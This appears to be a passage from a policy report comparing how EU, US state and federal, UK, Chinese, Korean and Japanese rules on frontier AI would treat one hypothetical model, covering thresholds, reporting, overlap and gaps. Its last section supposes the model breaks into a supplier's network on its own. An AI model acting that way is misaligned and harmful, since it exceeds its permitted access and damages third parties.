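The table's trigger column shows whether the invented model meets each test. The other columns describe what happens to a model that meets the test.

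| Regime | Trigger | Notice before release | Public report | Outside check | Power to block | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | 10^25 operations, or designation (met) | Within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that the model will | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can also test | Yes, for breaches; faster in an emergency | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
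| US Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability (probably met) | Voluntary | None | Government tests, if the developer agrees | None | None |
| US export controls | A Commerce Department decision | None | None | None | A license requirement for foreign access | Fines or prison |
| California and New York | 10^26 operations (not met) | None for a release; periodic summaries on internal use | By the time partners get the model | None required | None | $1 million per violation; in New York, $3 million for repeats |
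| Illinois | 10^26 operations (not met) | Same as California | Same as California | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 10^26 operations (not met) | None for a public release; reports on internal use | By release | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Emergency orders | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an order |
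| United Kingdom | None | Voluntary | None | AISI, if the developer agrees | None | None |
| China | Public service in mainland China (met if offered there) | Assessment and filing | None on dangerous abilities | Officials review the filing and can question the model | Yes, by not accepting the filing | The service stays off the market |
| South Korea | 10^26 operations and other conditions (not met) | None | None on test results | None required | Orders to stop or correct violations | 30 million won for disobeying an order |
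| Japan | None | None | None | Voluntary | None | None |

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the company uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations instead. The three state laws then apply. Giving the model to partners counts as deployment, so the company must publish its report by June 1 rather than wait for the public release. The company must also file a disclosure statement before developing the model in New York or Illinois, but the statement doesn't cover the model's abilities.

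The states might learn little from the quarterly summaries of internal use. If these are due on March 31 and June 30, the first one to cover the model would arrive four weeks after the public report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stronger, because a company needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule and the state may pass the summaries to other government bodies. Federal officials could then read a confidential summary that the developer had not sent them.

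A model can also cross the threshold after release, because the state laws count later training. If the company released the original model in July and added 6.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning in the fall, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26, and the updated model would need a public report that the original did not.

CSIS cites a May 2026 count by Epoch AI that found three models above the American threshold of 10^26 operations and about 15 between that and the EU threshold of 10^25. On that count, the EU threshold covers about six times as many models as the American one. The count depends on outside estimates, and Anthropic has since said that outsiders often overestimated the compute behind Claude, so some models may be in the wrong group.

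If the company publishes the original model's weights on July 1, its EU duties before release stay much the same, but a later fine wouldn't take the copies out of circulation. The unpublished American framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so the federal government might not review this one. AISI could test the model without permission, but only after the weights were public.

The EU rules still apply to a Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe. An American export letter would be useless because the model is already abroad. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that California's AI laws depend on where users are, not where a company is registered, although its examples do not include SB 53. Even if SB 53 applied to a Chinese developer with a larger model, California would struggle to collect a fine if the company had no American assets. The developer could also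 avoid China's filing requirement by selling only abroad.

In the last variation, the company cancels the release and keeps the model for its own staff. No American law then requires the company to tell anyone about the model, and the company might argue that the EU's definition excludes it too. If training used more than 10^26 operations, the states would get their periodic summaries, but the public would get no report because the company never deployed the model. An export letter could stop foreign employees from using the model, as the June letter did at Anthropic, but American employees could keep using it.

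### Whether one document can serve several regulators

A developer covered by both the European and state rules would probably want to use one safety framework for all of them. The rules overlap a good deal. CSIS compared nine texts and found the same four elements in each: a safety framework, some publication of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

But using one document could be legally risky. METR (2026) explains that the Code requires a company to send its framework to the AI Office and to publish a summary only where needed. The states require publication and can fine a company for breaking its own framework. California could therefore enforce a detailed promise written for European officials. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that it is unclear what counts as a violation under California's law. A cautious lawyer might recommend a detailed private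 framework for the EU and a vaguer public one for the states.

The EU regime focuses on submissions to the regulator, as Freshfields notes in a comparison with California's law. A company could shorten its European report on a model to produce the public American one, though Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The short public report could not replace the European one, which needs full test results and samples.

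The laws rarely let a developer meet one regime's requirements with paperwork prepared for another. The California, New York and Illinois laws accept only federal substitutes, and none provides for accepting a report written for the EU. California and New York accept federal substitutes only for incident reporting. Illinois would accept one for its whole act, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the federal standard must require audits at least as strict as the state's.

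Researchers have only begun to study this overlap. In April 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* found no published account of how the American rules fit together and proposed systematically comparing the compliance work one company must do across jurisdictions. METR's comparison, updated in July, does part of this for frontier models. It lists duties but doesn't measure how much compliance work a company could reuse.

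### Whether the strictest rule spreads

Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. Many companies did this with the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, because one system was easier to run than several. Davis Wright Tremaine similarly calls the three state laws a de facto national standard.

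This is plausible for work that a company does once per model. If outside evaluators spend 20 business days testing the model for the EU, American customers benefit from any fixes the company makes as a result. But the EU's testing doesn't give other jurisdictions the right to see the results. The company can send its full report to the AI Office and nothing to California, at no extra cost. It can also keep a model out of a strict jurisdiction, which becomes more attractive as compliance gets more expensive. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) identifies clashing jurisdictions as the biggest obstacle to making rules work together, and gives the EU act's costs for foreign companies as an example.

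The laws have often moved toward the milder version. CSIS reports that California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's governor narrowed the differences between the RAISE Act and SB 53 after the two bills raised concerns about a patchwork of rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. CSIS suggests that the final SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on later bills. Illinois is an exception because it kept its audit requirement.

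CSIS also doubts that the EU exported its rules to the United States. Many of the same experts, companies and campaign groups worked on both sets of rules, and President Biden's 2023 order influenced both. These shared origins explain the similarities at least as well as European influence does, but they also make the similarities weak evidence that the approach works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged in February that it was too early to assess how the European, South Korean and Californian rules would affect companies' practices or the risks themselves.

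Federal pressure could still weaken the state rules. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding to states with "onerous" ones. But states generally keep their laws unless Congress overrides them, according to the survey of American rules in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

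Testing under one set of rules can also delay testing under another. If the US government takes its full 30 days in May and asks the company to make other testers wait, as the White House did in September 2026, 22 weekdays remain before July 1. That is barely enough for the 20 business days in the EU's Code and leaves almost no time to fix what the evaluators find.

### What falls between the regimes

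Suppose that in April, while only employees have the original model, it breaks into an American supplier's network. Nobody is hurt, and the model doesn't deceive its developer. If the EU rules already apply, the company has five days to report the break-in to the AI Office as a serious cybersecurity breach. California wouldn't require a report even if the model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the break-in fits none of the state's four categories of reportable incident. European officials could therefore learn of the attack before any American official did.

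The regimes also cover different dangers. If the model were unusually good at manipulating people rather than at hacking, the EU would still require a risk assessment. The American order would not cover it, and the state laws do not list manipulation as a catastrophic risk.

CSIS recommends that American lawmakers consider letting officials designate dangerous models below the compute threshold, as the EU can. California already has a procedure that could lead to such a change. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model meets the definition, which favors a number such as training compute over a judgment about hacking ability. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass another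 law before California's rules covered the model in this example.
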